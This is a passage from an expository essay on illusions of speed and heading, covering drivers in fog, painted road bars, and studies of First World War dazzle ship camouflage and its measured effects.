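Uniform fading made the road seem to move more slowly, so people drove faster. Fog had the opposite effect. Pretto and colleagues suspected that the distribution of contrast mattered, because fog hides the distant road in the centre of the view but leaves the nearby ground at the edges visible. To test this, they created an "anti-fog" that hid nearby surfaces and left distant ones clear. Ten more drivers, aiming for 60 km/h, averaged 68 km/h in clear conditions, 53 in fog and 104 in anti-fog.

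The slow-speed model can explain the effect of uniform fading, but its simple form doesn't explain why two scenes with the same overall contrast produce opposite errors. *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired* also reports mixed results on whether low contrast makes speeds harder to tell apart, although the studies it describes all found that low contrast makes judgements of speed less accurate.

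Fog is still dangerous. Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, cites statistics suggesting that it doubles the risk of an accident, and describes an 87-vehicle pile-up on a Canadian highway in 1999. In the simulator's severe fog, drivers could see only about 10 metres ahead, a distance they would cover in half a second at their average speed of 70.9 km/h. They had slowed down, but not nearly enough to stop for an obstacle.

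The simulator results are harder to reconcile with behaviour on real roads. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* reports that excessive speed and short gaps between cars are both more common in fog. Drivers may follow too closely because other cars look farther away than they are, and they may speed for reasons unrelated to perception, such as wanting to keep up with traffic. The simulated road had no traffic or landmarks, so the simulator couldn't test these explanations.

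### Vehicle size and painted bars

Drivers waiting to cross a road have to judge when an approaching vehicle will arrive. In principle, the vehicle's size shouldn't matter, because the width of its image divided by the rate at which the image grows gives the time until arrival for both motorcycles and lorries.

A small vehicle's image grows more slowly than that of a large vehicle at the same distance and speed. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide and a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide are both 80 metres away and approaching at 20 metres per second. They will both arrive in 4 seconds, but the car's image widens by 0.32 degrees per second and the motorcycle's by only 0.14. People tend to judge that smaller vehicles will arrive later, which may lead drivers to pull out in front of motorcycles. Large vehicles can cause a different error, because larger objects generally appear to move more slowly. A driver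 at a level crossing might therefore underestimate the speed of a train.

Road engineers also use an illusion to slow drivers down. They paint bars across the road that get closer together as the driver nears a bend or roundabout. At a steady 20 metres per second, a driver passes 2.5 bars per second when the bars are 8 metres apart and 5 per second when they are 4 metres apart. The car seems to be speeding up, so the driver brakes.

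Thaler and Sunstein report in *Nudge* that a dangerous curve in Chicago had 36% fewer crashes in the six months after the city painted such lines than in the same months a year earlier. This comparison can't show how much the illusion contributed, because the lines also warn drivers about the curve, and crashes often decline after an unusually bad period even if nobody changes the road.

### Dazzle painting in the First World War

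Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917 and sank large numbers of merchant ships. That spring, the British marine artist Norman Wilkinson proposed painting ships in bold, contrasting shapes, a scheme that became known as dazzle. The zoologist John Graham Kerr had suggested breaking up ships' outlines with contrasting paint in 1914, and the two men later disputed the credit. By the end of the war, Britain had painted about 4,000 merchant ships and 400 naval vessels.

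Wilkinson intended dazzle paint on a ship to "deceive the attacker as to her size and course", according to a letter quoted in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* (Meese and Strong, 2025). Dazzle was not meant to hide the ship, which paint can't do in changing light and weather. A torpedo could take about a minute to reach its target, so a submarine crew had to estimate the ship's speed and heading and aim at where the ship would be.

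The effect of an error in judging a ship's course depends on the true course. Suppose a ship 100 metres long is 1,000 metres away and travelling at 12 knots, and the torpedo travels at 35 knots. If the crew thinks the ship is crossing at right angles but it is actually turned 20 degrees away from that course, the torpedo still hits about 25 metres from the middle of the ship. If the ship is turned 45 degrees away and the crew thinks the angle is 25, the same 20-degree error makes the torpedo pass almost 100 metres ahead of the middle and miss.

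### Blodgett's ship models

Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested dazzle in 1919. Six observers looked through a periscope at model ships on a belt painted to look like the sea, and turned a dial to show each ship's heading. Most of the 12 designs used forced perspective, in which the pattern gets finer towards the bow so that the bow seems farther away. Some average errors exceeded 60 degrees, while there was almost no error for plain grey and black ships, so the paint seemed extremely effective.

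Meese and Strong found serious problems when they reanalysed Blodgett's data. Some of Blodgett's averages were wrong, and it was unclear who had judged the plain ships or how often. Blodgett had also ignored the direction of the errors, which concealed two separate effects.

One effect was a twist, in which the pattern turned the bow away from the observer. The other was a bias towards the horizon, which made ships seem to travel more nearly sideways than they were. For ships heading partly towards the observer, the two effects add up. For ships heading partly away, the horizon bias turns the bow back towards the observer, so the twist partly cancels it. The average errors were 31.4 degrees for ships heading partly towards the observer and 18.0 for ships heading partly away, so

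horizon bias = (31.4 + 18.0) / 2 = 24.7 degrees

twist = (31.4 − 18.0) / 2 = 6.7 degrees

Leaving out one design with no clear perspective pattern changed these to 24.4 and 7.2 degrees. Something other than the forced perspective therefore caused most of the error.

To check this, Meese and Strong edited photographs of Blodgett's models to make the ships grey, and asked 16 people to judge the headings of both versions. The horizon bias was 19.4 degrees with and without dazzle. The paint made the bow appear to turn away by only 3.1 degrees. The photographs lacked the original colours and showed the ships from slightly higher up, which may have weakened the effect.

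The horizon bias resembles the best guesses of an ideal observer. A distant ship has almost the same silhouette whether it is heading 30 degrees towards the viewer or 30 degrees away, so guessing a sideways heading keeps the average error small. In this case, the horizon bias, which nobody designed, was several times as large as the illusion created by the camouflage.

*Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024) had already found both effects by showing 16 people a computer model of the liner *Mauretania* in six paint schemes. A regular pattern of circles produced a twist of about 10 degrees, but the ship's real wartime pattern produced barely more twist than plain grey. The grey ship had the largest horizon bias, perhaps because patterns make a ship's three-dimensional shape easier to see. In simulated torpedo attacks with these errors, dazzle gave little or no more protection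 overall than grey paint.

Dazzle might have worked better against experienced crews. People with more sailing experience had a smaller horizon bias but about the same twist, and further simulations suggested that with the smaller bias, the twist could protect fast ships. Wilkinson later explained that dazzle was mainly meant to mislead a submarine's crew when they first sighted the ship, so that they would move to a bad firing position. The experiments did not test this, and the simulations covered only the final aiming.

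### Dazzle and perceived speed

*Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception* (Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues, 2011) tested whether dazzle could also disguise speed. On each trial, people saw a moving rectangle and a moving blurred bar, one after the other, and said which was faster. The rectangle was either plain or patterned with stripes, zigzags or checks, and the researchers varied the bar's speed to find the point at which the two seemed equally fast. They tested two rectangle speeds and two levels of contrast. Only high-contrast zigzags and checks at the faster speed differed significantly from the plain rectangle, looking about 7% slower. The result for checks was weak (p = 0.04), given that there were 16 comparisons.

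The faster rectangle crossed 20 degrees of the viewer's field of vision per second. Lovell and colleagues calculate that a 100-metre ship at full speed, seen side-on from a kilometre away, covers only 0.7 degrees per second. There is therefore no evidence that this effect protected ships. The effect could matter for a vehicle passing someone with a grenade launcher. Scott-Samuel and colleagues estimate that if the target were a Land Rover travelling at 90 km/h, 70 metres away, a 7% error would make the grenade land about 90 centimetres behind its aiming point.

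### Why wartime losses do not settle the question

Enemy action hit 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917, the year dazzle painting began, and 1,649 in 1918. These totals don't show whether the paint worked, because other changes could explain them. Submarine activity had tripled when the number rose in 1917, and ships had started travelling in escorted convoys in the middle of that year, before the number fell.

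Comparing dazzle-painted ships with other ships also gives weak evidence about whether the paint worked, because the dazzle ships tended to be larger. In the British Admiralty's 1918 analysis, 38% of the dazzle ships were over 5,000 tons, compared with 13% of the others. Submarines attacked dazzle ships on 1.47% of voyages and other ships on 1.12%. Of the ships that torpedoes hit, 43% of the dazzle ships sank, compared with 54% of the others. Larger ships may attract more attacks and also survive more hits, which could produce both results even if the paint did nothing.

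The Americans emphasized that the enemy had sunk only 1% of their painted ships, but this figure is hard to interpret without the loss rate for similar unpainted ships. To find out whether the paint protected ships, the navies would have had to choose at random which ones to paint. The Australian National Maritime Museum (2014) reports that the Royal Navy's 1918 enquiry found that dazzle had little effect on the rate of attacks but significantly improved the morale of merchant crews. Dazzle may therefore have been useful even if it deceived few submariners.

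### Measurements that do not share the eye's assumptions

Pilots and submariners could both correct these errors by measuring the same quantity in another way. An altimeter measures height without relying on the runway being level or 45 metres wide. German submariners had books that listed the dimensions of enemy ships. If a ship was 150 metres long but appeared to span only 130 metres, its course was about 30 degrees from perpendicular to the line of sight, regardless of the paint on its hull. This didn't show whether the ship was heading towards or away from the submarine, but watching it for longer could.

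A second measurement helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. At Tallahassee, the PAPI lights removed the need to judge the runway's shape, but they relied on the first officer's colour vision. A second image classifier may not be an independent check on the first, because adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers. A distance sensor would be a better check on whether an object is there, although it can't detect the writing on a stop sign.

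Replacing the human eye with a machine also changes which patterns an attacker should use. *Dynamic Dazzle Distorts Speed Perception* notes that navies generally no longer rely on human vision to aim at other ships. In May 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks painted in dazzle patterns appeared on social media. The paint was supposedly meant to confuse Ukrainian drones guided by artificial intelligence. A pattern that misleads a person about a truck's heading won't necessarily mislead a drone, so the pattern's designers would have to test it on the drone's own recognition system or one like it.
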